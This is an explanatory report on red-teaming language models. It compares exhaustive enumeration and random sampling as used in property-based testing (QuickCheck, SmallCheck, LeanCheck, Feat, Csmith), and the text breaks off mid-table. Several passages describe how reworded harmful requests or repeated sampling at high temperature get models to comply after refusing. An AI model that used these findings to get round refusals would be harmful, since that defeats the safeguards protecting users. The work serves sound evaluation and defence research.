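# Combining exhaustive enumeration and random sampling in red-teaming language models

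## What does it mean to cover the space of prompts?

Red-teaming a language model means testing it with inputs meant to bring out harmful or forbidden behaviour. Much of this is trial and error, in which people or programs write prompts, send them to the model and look for bad responses. Software engineers have a more orderly method called property-based testing. They state a rule that a program must always obey, and a second program generates inputs that might break it. Some versions, called combined testing here, check every input up to a size limit and draw larger ones at random.

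Combining exhaustive enumeration with random sampling might catch rare unsafe behaviour that random red-teaming misses. But unlike lists of numbers, prompts in ordinary language have no natural order by size, and there are too many to try them all. Before comparing the methods, we need to define what it means to cover the prompts, and there is more than one sensible definition.

### Tokens, prompts and sampled responses

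A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions from the developer. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The result is one sampled response, and the same prompt may produce a different one next time. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At zero, the model takes the most probable token each time, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

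This matters for safety because a model can refuse a request on one draw and grant it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5 to 12 percent, which Larsen attributes to hardware arithmetic and noise in the judge.

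So the natural measure for a single prompt is the probability that a sampled response shows the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found many prompts for which it was below one in a hundred but not zero.

### Finding failures and measuring them

People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition from a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on how to assess it.

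Some red teams only want to find failures, while others report an attack success rate, the share of their attack goals that they achieve. This difference matters a good deal for coverage. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe finding failures as a kind of existence proof, because a single harmful response shows, without any statistics, that the model can produce one. An attack success rate depends on which prompts the team chose, how many tries it allowed for each and who judged the results. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares finding failures to driving practice and measuring a rate to a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the difficult manoeuvres because they are difficult, while an examiner wants to know how the candidate will drive on ordinary roads.

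### Property, generator and oracle

Property-based testing has three parts. A property, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) define it in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, is a statement about a program's behaviour that must hold for every valid input. A generator produces inputs. An oracle looks at each input together with the program's output and decides whether the property held. If f is the program, pre the condition that makes an input valid and P the property, the tester would like to know whether

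for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

and settles for checking the inputs that the generator supplies, because the full set is usually too large. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, give the textbook case: reversing a list twice should restore it. If a programmer claims by mistake that one reversal leaves every list unchanged, the test soon turns up a counterexample such as [0, 1].

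The same parts fit a test of refusals, though less snugly.

| | Sorting function | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Property | For every list of integers, the output is in ascending order | For every request to help threaten a named person, the model refuses |
| Generator | Produces lists of integers, with empty lists, repeats and negative numbers among them | Produces such requests in many wordings, languages and settings |
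| Oracle | Compares each element of the output with the next | A person or a judge model reads the response and decides whether it is a refusal |
| Invalid input | A list that contains text | A reworded request that has lost its harmful intent |
| Failure that the oracle may miss | An ordered output with elements missing | A response that opens with a refusal and then helps |

Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that drops numbers. It passes the order check, so the oracle must also check that the output holds the same elements as the input. No comparably short rule distinguishes a language model's refusal from help.

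*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The properties tested came from safety claims in the models' system cards, which developers publish with a release. A generator reworded 97 harmful benchmark requests in controlled ways to produce 1,836 variants. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases where a model appeared to refuse the original request but comply with the variant, and human reviewers upheld 19 of them. In the rest, either the rewording had removed the harmful intent, which made the input invalid, or the model had not really complied.

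False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Chouldechova and colleagues write the failure rate that a judge will report, on average, as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose that one response in a million is unsafe, and that the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags one harmless response in a thousand. A million responses then yield one real failure and about a thousand false alarms.

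The two columns also differ in whether one run is enough to check a case. It is enough for an ordinary sorting function, which returns the same output whenever it is given the same list. A language model's response to the same prompt can vary, so one response doesn't establish whether the model refuses that prompt. A usable refusal property therefore has to specify a maximum elicitation probability.

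### Two sources of rarity

Let P(x) be the share of users' messages that consist of prompt x. Taken together these shares form the deployment distribution, which Zhao calls the operational profile, after the older literature on software reliability. With p(x) for the elicitation probability, the overall failure rate is

Σ P(x) × p(x)

summed over all prompts. In Zhao's version for conventional software, a 0 or a 1 stands in place of p(x), since a fixed program either fails on an input or does not.

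A term in this sum can be small for two quite different reasons. Users may hardly ever send the prompt, or the model may hardly ever fail on it. Here are two invented prompts that contribute equally:

| | Seldom-sent prompt | Common prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Unsafe responses to it | All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Contribution to the overall failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
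| Chance that one response to the prompt reveals the failure | 100% | 0.01% |
| Chance that 30,000 responses to the prompt reveal it | 100% | 95% |
| Chance that 30,000 messages drawn from ordinary traffic reveal it | 3% | 3% |

A one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response matters at the scale of a popular chatbot. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If either prompt were sent that often, it would produce about 2,500 unsafe responses a day.

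A tester who samples ordinary traffic has the same poor chance of finding either failure. A tester who works through a list of prompts, sampling one response to each, finds the failure on the rarely sent prompt at once if that prompt is on the list, but almost certainly misses the failure on the common prompt. Finding that failure requires sampling many responses to the same prompt. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) treat searching through inputs and searching through outputs as separate tasks. For the search through outputs, they give the formula behind the 95 percent in the table. If a response is unsafe with probability ρ, then N independent responses include at least one unsafe response with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^N.

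Enumeration therefore means less here than it does in software. A list may contain every prompt of some kind and still leave most of the model's possible responses untested.

### Three meanings of coverage

Testers may use "coverage" to mean the share of possible inputs they tested, the share of the deployment distribution those inputs account for, or the share of failure modes (classes of failures with a common cause) they found. One of these shares can be close to 100% while another is close to zero.

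Suppose an assistant accepts only 1,000 prompts and gives the same response every time a given prompt is repeated. Ten of the prompts make up 90 percent of the traffic, and the other 990 share the remaining 10 percent equally. The assistant has four failure modes, all among the 990. One appears in English prompts, and the other three appear only in the 90 Welsh prompts.

| Test set | Share of possible inputs | Share of deployment | Failure modes found |
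|---|---|---|---|
| The ten common prompts | 1% | 90% | 0 of 4 |
| The 900 uncommon English prompts | 90% | 9% | 1 of 4 |
| Four prompts, one for each failure mode | 0.4% | 0.04% | 4 of 4 |

Nobody could assemble the last set without already knowing where the failures are. Good red-teamers try to approach it by guesswork and experience.

Each of these shares is hard to compute for real models. There are so many possible token sequences that any test set covers practically none of them, and a share of inputs is meaningful only within a region small enough to list.

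Measuring coverage as a share of deployment requires access to traffic, which developers have and outsiders mostly lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew real ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random and replaced the old model's last response in each with one from an unreleased model. They say this largely reduces coverage to two more tractable problems, drawing enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough to notice failures. Their sample left out enterprise and API traffic, so it covers only part of the models' use.

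The share of failure modes a search has found is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many exist. One solution is to fix a list of categories in advance. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of six threat categories in which a search has found at least one failure, so that many variants of one attack don't count as broad coverage. This precaution is useful because, according to *AutoPI* (2026), a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what already worked. However, the measure leaves out any kind of failure that the list's makers did not think of.

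Ecologists counting species in a rainforest don't know the total either, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to software testing. It distinguishes the share of all species that have been seen from the share of individual animals that belong to a species already seen. In a forest with a few abundant species and thousands of rare ones, the share of animals can be near 100 percent while the share of species is still low. In software testing, the animals are test inputs and the species are kinds of program behaviour, including bugs.

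A long list of failure modes does not by itself mean that the risk is high. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

### Ordinary users and adversaries

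That arithmetic holds for ordinary users. Their prompts come from the deployment distribution, so a fault that those prompts almost never reach almost never hurts them. An adversary chooses the prompt, so P(x) no longer matters and the relevant quantity is the largest p(x) among the prompts the adversary can reach.

Jones and colleagues define two measures of risk. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n messages produces the behaviour when the model responds once to each. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n sampled prompts. Even worst-query risk may understate the danger, because an adversary can use each refusal to choose the next prompt rather than sampling at random.

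The two prompts from the earlier table are equally dangerous to the public, but the rarely sent one is far more useful to an adversary because it works every time once someone knows it. The common one needs about 7,000 tries for an even chance of at least one unsafe response, which a script could manage but which would likely attract notice. Repetition becomes a serious attack when the elicitation probability is higher. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success, while an earlier study that took a single response to each prompt had reported 31 percent. The two studies used different judges and some of the prompts were fairly innocent, so the gap is only approximate.

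Averages are a poor guide to an adversary's chances of success. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model refuses or steers away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and harm categories. The remaining 11.1 percent could be occasional failures spread across many prompts, or a few prompts that always work.

Whether combined testing finds rare unsafe behaviour better than random red-teaming for the same effort probably depends on who is sending the prompts. For ordinary users, random samples of their own traffic focus testing on the kinds of prompts they send, and listing every prompt of some unusual kind adds little unless people use such prompts. But random sampling can't reliably find behaviour below a certain frequency. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts this limit at about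 one message in 200,000 for its own method, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer.

Against an adversary, the advantage could shift to enumeration, because a sample of traffic will rarely include a prompt that almost nobody sends, while enumerating every prompt in the right region will reach it. But the adversary can also search outside that region. How much enumeration helps therefore depends on how much of the prompt space can be listed and whether the listed part contains the dangerous prompts.

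## How does property-based testing combine exhaustive and random generation?

Exhaustive and random generation are easier to understand on ordinary programs, where a tester can list the inputs and usually needs to try each one only once. Most of the tools come from the programming language Haskell. The oldest, QuickCheck, draws inputs at random. SmallCheck, LeanCheck and Feat list them from smallest to largest, but they don't all measure size the same way.

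A convenient example is the binary tree, which is either a leaf or a branch that holds two smaller trees. There are infinitely many binary trees, as there are prompts, but the trees have a natural order.

### Random inputs of growing size

A QuickCheck generator builds a value by a series of random choices. For a tree, it chooses between a leaf and a branch, and after each branch it makes the same choice for both of the trees inside. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, point out a trap in this. If the generator picks a branch twice as often as a leaf, it has only an even chance of ever finishing. Call that chance q. The generator finishes at once with probability 1/3, and otherwise it has to finish two more trees, so

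q = 1/3 + 2/3 × q²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and for a process of this kind the smaller one is correct.

QuickCheck keeps random trees finite by giving the generator a size parameter along with its random seed. At size 0, the tree generator returns a leaf. At larger sizes, it picks a branch four times as often as a leaf and passes half the size, rounded down, to each of the two subtrees, so the size eventually reaches 0. QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default, and in version 2.6 the size rises from 0 on the first test to 99 on the last.

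The writer of a generator decides what size means. The standard generator for lists picks a length between 0 and the size, and the one for integers picks a number between minus the size and plus the size. *Property testing in depth* (2020) shows how these limits can hide a failure. Given the false claim that every integer is less than 100, QuickCheck reports 100 passed tests, because the size never rises above 99 and no test tries the number 100.

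Conditions on the input can also distort the sample. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Random lists are almost never sorted unless they are short, so of the 100 lists that passed in one run, 49 were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 were longer. They recommend using a generator that produces only sorted lists instead. Random tests always draw from a distribution that somebody designed, and running more of them does not help with inputs that the distribution leaves out.

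### Listing inputs by depth or by size

SmallCheck tests every value up to a depth limit, then raises the limit and continues, with no randomness (Runciman, Naylor and Lindblad, 2008, *SmallCheck and Lazy SmallCheck*). The depth of a tree is the number of branches on the longest path from the top to a leaf. LeanCheck and Feat order values by size instead, which for these trees is the number of branches in the whole tree.

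Here are the nine smallest trees, with "o" for a leaf and a pair of brackets for a branch:

| Branches | Depth | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | o |
| 1 | 1 | (o o) |
| 2 | 2 | (o (o o)) and ((o o) o) |
| 3 | 2 | ((o o) (o o)) |
| 3 | 3 | (o (o (o o))), (o ((o o) o)), ((o (o o)) o) and (((o o) o) o) |

The two orders first differ at three branches. In a list ordered by size, the five three-branch trees stay together. In a list ordered by depth, the balanced one is grouped with the two-branch trees, and the other four are in the next group, with trees of up to seven branches.

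The gap then widens quickly. A tree of depth at most d is either a leaf or a branch with two trees of depth at most d − 1, so each count is one more than the square of the previous count.

| Limit | Trees up to this depth | Trees with up to this many branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 9 |
| 4 | 677 | 23 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 65 |
| 6 | about 210 billion | 197 |

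Suppose a program fails only on a tree whose six branches form a single line. Testing trees in order of size reaches it within the first 197 trees, while testing them in order of depth requires testing 458,330 others first.

SmallCheck's users run into this in practice. *QuickCheck vs. SmallCheck* (2018), by SmallCheck's maintainer at the time, reports 189 tests at depth 5 and 6,479 at depth 6 for a standard Haskell tree type, so someone willing to run 1,000 tests has to settle for 189. The problem is worse for types with many kinds of parts. When Duregård, Jansson and Wang (2012) listed Haskell expressions in *Feat*, SmallCheck produced 951 up to depth 3 and could not finish depth 4 in several hours. More than half of the first 10,000 expressions it reached at depth 4 had over 20 parts. Feat, which lists expressions by size instead of depth, had only 49 to test at size 6, and testing at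 one of the early sizes revealed a bug that SmallCheck had missed.

Going by size only postpones the explosion, though. There are about 6.6 billion binary trees with exactly 20 branches.

*Tools for Discovery, Refinement and Generalization of Functional Properties by Enumerative Testing* (Matela Braquehais, 2017) describes LeanCheck, which sorts values into tiers, one for each size, and builds each tier from the tiers of smaller values. For example, a binary tree with three branches has one at the top and two divided between its left and right sides. There are two trees with both on the right, one with one on each side, and two with both on the left, for a total of five.

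Feat can do the same sum without building the trees, and this lets it jump straight to any place in the list. Say we want the 17th tree. The sizes up to three branches account for nine, so it is the eighth of the 14 trees with four branches. Of these, five have nothing on the left and two have a single branch there. The eighth is therefore the first tree with two branches on the left and one on the right. By this method Duregård and colleagues fetched the Haskell expression at position 10^100 in under a second. (Feat counts leaves as well as branches, but for binary trees the order comes out the same.)

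Direct access also makes random sampling easy. Feat counts the values up to some size, draws a random number no larger than the count and fetches the value in that position. Every value then has the same chance of being chosen, which is hard to achieve with QuickCheck's step-by-step choices. Most of the values drawn will be large. For example, 132 of the 197 trees with up to six branches have exactly six. Uniform sampling therefore produces few of the small values that enumeration already covers.

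### Smallest failures and shrinking

If a tool tests every input in order from smallest to largest, the first failure it finds is also a smallest one, because everything smaller has already passed. Random testing doesn't guarantee this, and the failing inputs it finds tend to include parts that are irrelevant to the failure. According to *SmartCheck* (Pike, 2014), John Hughes, one of QuickCheck's two creators, has found in industrial work that random failures would often be too large to be much use without some way of reducing them.

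Reducing a failing input is called shrinking. After a failure, QuickCheck lists slightly smaller variants of the input and tests them one by one. The first variant that fails replaces the input, and the process starts again. When no variant on the list fails, QuickCheck reports the current input.

Matela Braquehais shows the difference with a faulty sorting function that discards repeated numbers. The property being tested is that each number occurs as often after sorting as before.

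| Method | Number | List |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing without shrinking | −14 | [−9, −14, −4, −10, 6, −13, −14, 10, −2] |
| Random testing with shrinking | −2 | [−2, −2] |
| Enumeration | 0 | [0, 0] |

Enumeration reached the simplest failing case in four tests. The random run with shrinking took 65 tests and 10 successful shrinks and still did not reach it. The failure needs three equal numbers, so changing any one of them from −2 to 0 makes it disappear. To keep the failure, the shrinker would have to change all three together, but it changes only one at a time.

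In *Why not use smallcheck?* (2026), Haskell programmers argued about how much this matters. One had found that such shrinking copes with one or two links between parts of an input but soon stalls when there are many, especially when the input resembles code. This programmer valued starting with the simplest cases mainly because it gives a truly minimal example, rather than because it finds more bugs. The current maintainer of SmallCheck disagrees, and since 2023 the library has carried a notice that calls it "largely obsolete" next to random generators with good shrinking.

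Enumerating small inputs and shrinking larger failing ones both assume that a given input either always fails or never does. A language model's responses to the same prompt vary, so an enumerator could miss a short prompt that sometimes fails, and a shrinker could reject a simpler prompt that still sometimes fails. Both methods would therefore need to sample several responses at each step.

### One failure among a hundred inputs

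In his 2019 talk *Integrating random and enumerative Property-Based Testing*, Hughes compared the efficiency of the methods on a property that takes whole numbers from 1 to 100 and fails only for 67.

| Method | Average tests to find the failure | Tests to exclude it with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 100 | 458 |
| Enumeration in random order | 50.5 | 99 |

Random testing draws a fresh number each time and may repeat itself. Every test has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting 67. If E is the average number of tests needed, the tester spends one test and, 99 times out of 100, is back at the start:

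E = 1 + 0.99 × E

This gives E = 100. The chance of missing 67 in k tests is 0.99^k. For 99 percent confidence, that has to fall to 0.01, so

k = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2

Enumeration in random order shuffles the hundred numbers and tests each one once. The failure is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to 100, so finding it takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 100) / 100 = 50.5 tests. The chance of finding it within k tests is k/100, so 99 tests find it 99 percent of the time and 100 tests always find it. A hundred random draws with repeats allowed find it only 63 percent of the time.

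Enumeration in ascending order always reaches 67 on test 67, which is later than the shuffled average. If the failure were at 3, ascending order would find it much sooner than the shuffled average. A fixed order helps only when the tester has some reason to expect failures early in that order.

Never repeating an input halves the average number of tests needed to find a single failing input and cuts the number needed for 99 percent confidence by a factor of about 4.6, but only when the tester can get through a good part of the list. With a million possible inputs and 1,000 tests, random draws would find a single failing input with probability 0.09995 percent, and enumeration in random order would find it with probability 0.1 percent, because hardly any draw is a repeat in a space that large. Enumeration can do much better than chance there only if the order of the list makes failing inputs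 likely to come early.

Order can also make a failure harder to reach, as in a second comparison in Hughes's slides, where a limit rises from 1 to 8 for an unnamed property.

| Limit | Average tests, QuickCheck | Position of the failure in LeanCheck's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 47 | 5 |
| 3 | 201 | 43 |
| 4 | 1,170 | 695 |
| 5 | 6,757 | 22,255 |
| 6 | 71,429 | 1,424,351 |
| 7 | 526,315 | 128 to 256 million |
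| 8 | 5.5 million | 32 to 64 billion |

Enumeration needs fewer tests than random testing up to a limit of 4, and more from 5 onwards. At each step, the number of tests grows between threefold and elevenfold for random testing. For enumeration, it grows fivefold at first, then about ninefold, 16-fold, 32-fold and 64-fold. In the last row, enumeration needs thousands of times as many tests as random testing.

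*Why not use smallcheck?* gives the example of some sorting programs that use one method for short lists and switch to another at around 18 elements. If the second method is broken, failures are common among long lists, but no list of 17 elements or fewer will reveal them. SmallCheck, which tests short lists first, ran about 65,000 tests in ten minutes on a mock-up of such a program and was nowhere near a list of 18 elements. QuickCheck, which generates lists at random, can produce one on its 19th test, when the size reaches 18, and has a better than even chance of having done so by its 23rd.

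### Running both methods

Neither method is best in every case, so it makes sense to use both. The simplest way is to test every input up to some size and then sample larger ones at random. Feat uses a variation in which the tester sets a maximum number of tests for each size. It tests every value of a given size if the number of values is within that limit, and otherwise tests the maximum number, evenly spaced. With a maximum of 20, it would test all 23 binary trees with up to four branches, then 20 of the 42 with five branches, 20 of the 132 with six, and so on. The samples of larger trees are systematic rather than random, but they serve the same purpose.

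Several tools put both methods within reach and leave the combining to the user:

- Matela Braquehais lists Feat, GenCheck and Irulan as the Haskell tools that allow both. Feat's published package has only exhaustive testing ready to run, so a tester who wants a mixture has to program it.
- AutoCheck offers both for OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, and for WhyML, a language for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. Erard, Giorgetti and Ricciardi describe it in *Towards Random and Enumerative Testing for OCaml and WhyML Properties*.
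- QuickChick is a random tester for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Dubois and Giorgetti, in *Tests and Proofs for Custom Data Generators*, added exhaustive testing up to a size limit, so that people can look for a counterexample to a conjecture before they spend time trying to prove it.

Erard and colleagues give two reasons for having both enumeration and random testing. Enumeration becomes too slow beyond fairly small inputs, while random testing can still be used on larger ones. But random testing is nearly useless for checking claims that an input with a given feature exists, because there may be only one such input and a random draw will rarely find it. Enumeration can find that input, or show that there is none below a certain size.

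Testing can show that no counterexample exists only if the list of inputs has no gaps, and a bug in the program that generates the list could easily leave some. AutoCheck therefore uses enumerators with formal proofs. Ideally, the proofs show that the first item is the smallest possible, the last is the largest, and no valid item is missing between them. For some enumerators this is too hard, so the developers prove only that each item is larger than the one before, which does not rule out gaps.

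Running the methods in sequence wastes the effort put into the first if only the second would find the failure. Hughes proposed merging them instead. In his scheme, a generator returns a list of values rather than a single value, in an order that may depend on the random seed. The scheme can then combine two such lists into one stream of tests, choosing the list for each value at random, with weights that the tester sets.

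If the merged run gives the two methods equal weight or alternates between them, it needs at most about twice as many tests as the better method alone. In Hughes's second comparison, at a limit of 3, enumeration alone needs 43 tests and random testing needs 201 on average, while alternating needs at most 86. At a limit of 6, alternating needs at most about 143,000 on average, against 1.4 million for enumeration alone. A tester who doesn't know which method would find a failure sooner might well accept the extra tests.

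*Tinycheck* (2026), a small Haskell library that grew out of the argument over SmallCheck, also merges lists by alternating between them, but all of its lists are enumerations. To get a particular kind of value early, a user can add a list of such values to the mixture.

### Covering every pair

Another way to combine the methods is to cover every small combination of features and choose the rest at random. Hughes gives the example of an application that has to work on three operating systems (Windows, Mac and Linux), two browsers (Firefox and Chrome), two versions of the internet protocol (IPv4 and IPv6), two makes of processor (Intel and AMD) and three databases (MySQL, Sybase and Oracle). These five features, called factors, make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 configurations.

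Many failures will not depend on all five factors. If the program breaks whenever it runs on a Mac with Sybase, any test with that pair will reveal the failure, whatever the browser or processor. The five factors contain 57 such pairs of values, and each test covers ten of them, so a small set of tests can include them all. Such a set is called a covering array. An array of strength two includes every pair of values from different factors, an array of strength three includes every triple, and so on. In Hughes's scheme, the tester chooses the strength.

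| Strength | What the tests include | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One configuration chosen at random | 1 |
| 1 | Every value of every factor | 3 |
| 2 | Every pair of values from two factors | 15 |
| 5 | Every configuration | 72 |

In the three tests that Hughes shows for strength 1, Chrome appears only with IPv4, so they would miss a failure that needs Chrome and IPv6. Tests at strength 2 would catch it. Another table in the slides covers every pair in ten tests rather than fifteen. At least nine are needed, because there are nine ways to combine an operating system with a database.

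If 15 configurations were drawn at random, each would have a 1 in 9 chance of combining a Mac with Sybase, and about 17 percent of the time none of them would. The array is not guaranteed to catch failures that depend on three factors. For example, none of Hughes's 15 tests runs Firefox on Linux with Oracle, though another run with a different seed may include that combination.

The method requires less of the inputs than listing them by size does, because a tester needs only a few factors and a short list of values for each. A prompt's factors could include its topic, style and language. Size is harder to fit into the method. For a range of integers, Hughes suggests that a strength of k might mean testing the first k numbers, the last k, and k random ones from the middle. In his slides, he leaves open what strength should mean for other kinds of data and whether the whole scheme would find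 bugs faster.

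## Which method finds more bugs in ordinary software?

Examples can easily be constructed to favour either enumeration or random testing, so the useful evidence comes from trying both on many bugs. Two well-known cases seem to disagree. In a large comparison on Haskell programs, an enumeration tool found more bugs than an automatically derived random generator. In tests of C compilers, a random generator did better, and its developers dropped the exhaustive one. Differences in how much work went into each random generator explain much of this disagreement.

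### Injected bugs in Haskell programs

*Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the Haskell tools on 167 tasks. Each task pairs a bug deliberately added to a working program with a property that the bug breaks. The programs handle binary search trees, red-black trees (search trees that keep themselves balanced) and two small programming languages. Each tool had ten attempts of up to 60 seconds at each task, and a task counted as solved only if all ten attempts found the bug.

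The researchers tested QuickCheck with two generators. A library derived one automatically from the input's type, without regard to which inputs the property accepts as valid. The researchers wrote the other by hand to produce only valid inputs.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck, hand-written generator | 100% |
| LeanCheck | 82% |
| QuickCheck, automatically derived generator | 74% |
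| SmallCheck | 35% |

Random testing came both first and third, and the gap between the two enumeration tools was wider than the gap between LeanCheck and either random generator. On one search-tree task, LeanCheck took about a hundredth of a second and SmallCheck took 26 seconds. This may be partly because SmallCheck moves on to large trees sooner. Its first thousand trees have up to ten nodes, while LeanCheck's have at most four. In a search tree, every value must be greater than everything to its left and less than everything to its right, so a large tree is rarely valid by chance. Only 1 percent of SmallCheck's thousand trees were valid, compared with 13 percent of LeanCheck's. LeanCheck also ran over a hundred times as many tests per second.

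LeanCheck outperformed the derived QuickCheck generator largely because it was more reliable. It solved 13 tasks that QuickCheck did not, but in 10 of those QuickCheck found the bug in some of its attempts. QuickCheck might take less than a second on one attempt, nearly a minute on the next, and run out of time on another. LeanCheck tests the same inputs in the same order every time, and was inconsistent on only one task, where it needed between 55 and 65 seconds.

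The scoring rule puts random methods at a disadvantage, because a generator that finds a bug in 90 percent of attempts has only a 35 percent chance of finding it ten times in a row. Someone who can rerun the tests would see less difference between the tools. But rerunning them won't help an enumerator that ran out of time well before reaching the failure, because it will stop at about the same place again.

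SmallCheck's results also depended on the order of a property's inputs, which hardly matters in random testing. Many of the properties take several inputs, such as two trees and a number. When Keles and colleagues put the number before the trees, SmallCheck solved 17 more tasks on which it had previously run out of time, some of them almost instantly. That would raise its overall score from 35 to about 45 percent. LeanCheck solved one more task after the same change. The researchers had put the trees first by convention and noticed the effect only much later.

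Keles and colleagues also tested how the size of random inputs affects bug-finding. They used a hand-written generator to make search trees of chosen sizes, from three nodes to 30. Small trees were generally enough, and some bugs took far more tests to find as the trees grew. Testers often assume instead that larger inputs are better, since one large input can exercise many behaviours at once.

One of those bugs shows up only when a test uses the same key twice. The generator drew keys from a range twice as large as the tree. If it drew both keys that way, they would match one time in 6 with three-node trees and one time in 60 with 30-node trees. Another bug made deletion work only for the key at the top of the tree. A test could expose it only by picking both the top key and the key that would replace it, which is also less likely in a larger tree.

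### Random and exhaustive generators for C compilers

Csmith generates random C programs for testing compilers. In *Generating a Random Program vs. Generating All Programs*, John Regehr recalls that while his group was developing Csmith, his student Yang Chen also built a generator that produced every C program up to a size limit. This exhaustive generator was fairly good at finding compiler bugs, and because it went from small programs to large ones, the first program that triggered a bug didn't need to be shrunk. But Csmith worked better, and the group dropped the exhaustive generator. Regehr gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

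In principle, the two kinds of generator differ only in how they handle choices. The random generator picks one option, while the exhaustive generator takes every option in turn. A 32-bit constant has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an exhaustive generator has to try them all. A program with two such constants has about 1.8 × 10^19 versions that differ only in those values. Regehr calls this "a bit of a showstopper" for C. He later wrote an exhaustive generator for LLVM, a simpler language that compilers use internally, where he could limit values to three bits, which allows eight possibilities.

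The number of programs to enumerate also rises sharply, with no benefit to testing, if the generator can produce functions that compute something and then return one of their inputs unchanged. A random generator can produce such programs too, but it wastes only the tests it runs on them.

Random generators need the right probabilities. Regehr's group spent "an enormous amount of time" tuning Csmith to make it often produce something useful. His LLVM generator makes many of its decisions through a series of two-way choices. This works well when it explores both options each time, but when it picks one at random, the resulting programs are extremely lopsided.

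Csmith is therefore more like the hand-written generators in the Haskell experiment than like the automatically derived one. In both settings, a carefully built random generator beat enumeration. In the Haskell experiment, enumeration in order of size did better than the automatically derived generator, which was not built with such care.

The inputs differ too. A search tree with four or five nodes exercises most of the code that handles search trees, while a C program of comparable size leaves most of a compiler's code unused. Compiling a program also takes much longer than inserting a number into a tree, so a compiler tester can try fewer inputs in the same time.

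### The small-scope hypothesis

Enumeration can find a bug only if some input small enough to enumerate triggers it. The small-scope hypothesis is the claim that most bugs have such an input. Nobody can prove it for programs in general. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) shows that even for a simple class of logic programs, no procedure can always decide whether passing every test up to a given size means the program is correct. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes from experiments.

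One of the first studies appeared as a draft in 2002, and *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, describes it more fully. The researchers took ten data structures written in Java, including search trees, heaps and linked lists, and made between 205 and 297 altered versions of each. Each version had one small change, such as "<" in place of "<=" or one variable in place of another. They then ran the versions on every valid input up to a size limit and counted those whose output differed from the original's.

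With limits between 4 and 7, the tests caught over 90 percent of the altered versions for eight of the ten structures. For search trees, a limit of 6 caught 99 percent. The two lowest scores, 89 and 90 percent, probably understate how well the method works. For Fibonacci heaps, which had one of those scores, every surviving version the researchers inspected behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught it.

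Raising the limit slightly can expose a bug that smaller tests miss. In one example, the method that removes an item from a search tree contains a loop, and one of the changes makes the loop start over from the same place each time instead of moving down the tree. In trees with up to four nodes, the loop never runs more than once, so the change has no effect, even though these trees exercise every line of the method. With five nodes, the loop can run twice, and then the altered version never finishes.

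Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment on answer-set programs, which state the rules that a solution must obey and leave a solver to find the solutions. They measured the size of an input by the number of different objects it mentions. Here are four of their 20 benchmark problems:

| Problem | Share of altered programs caught as the limit rises |
|---|---|
| Reachability in a graph | 25% at 1, 96% at 2, 100% at 3 |
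| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
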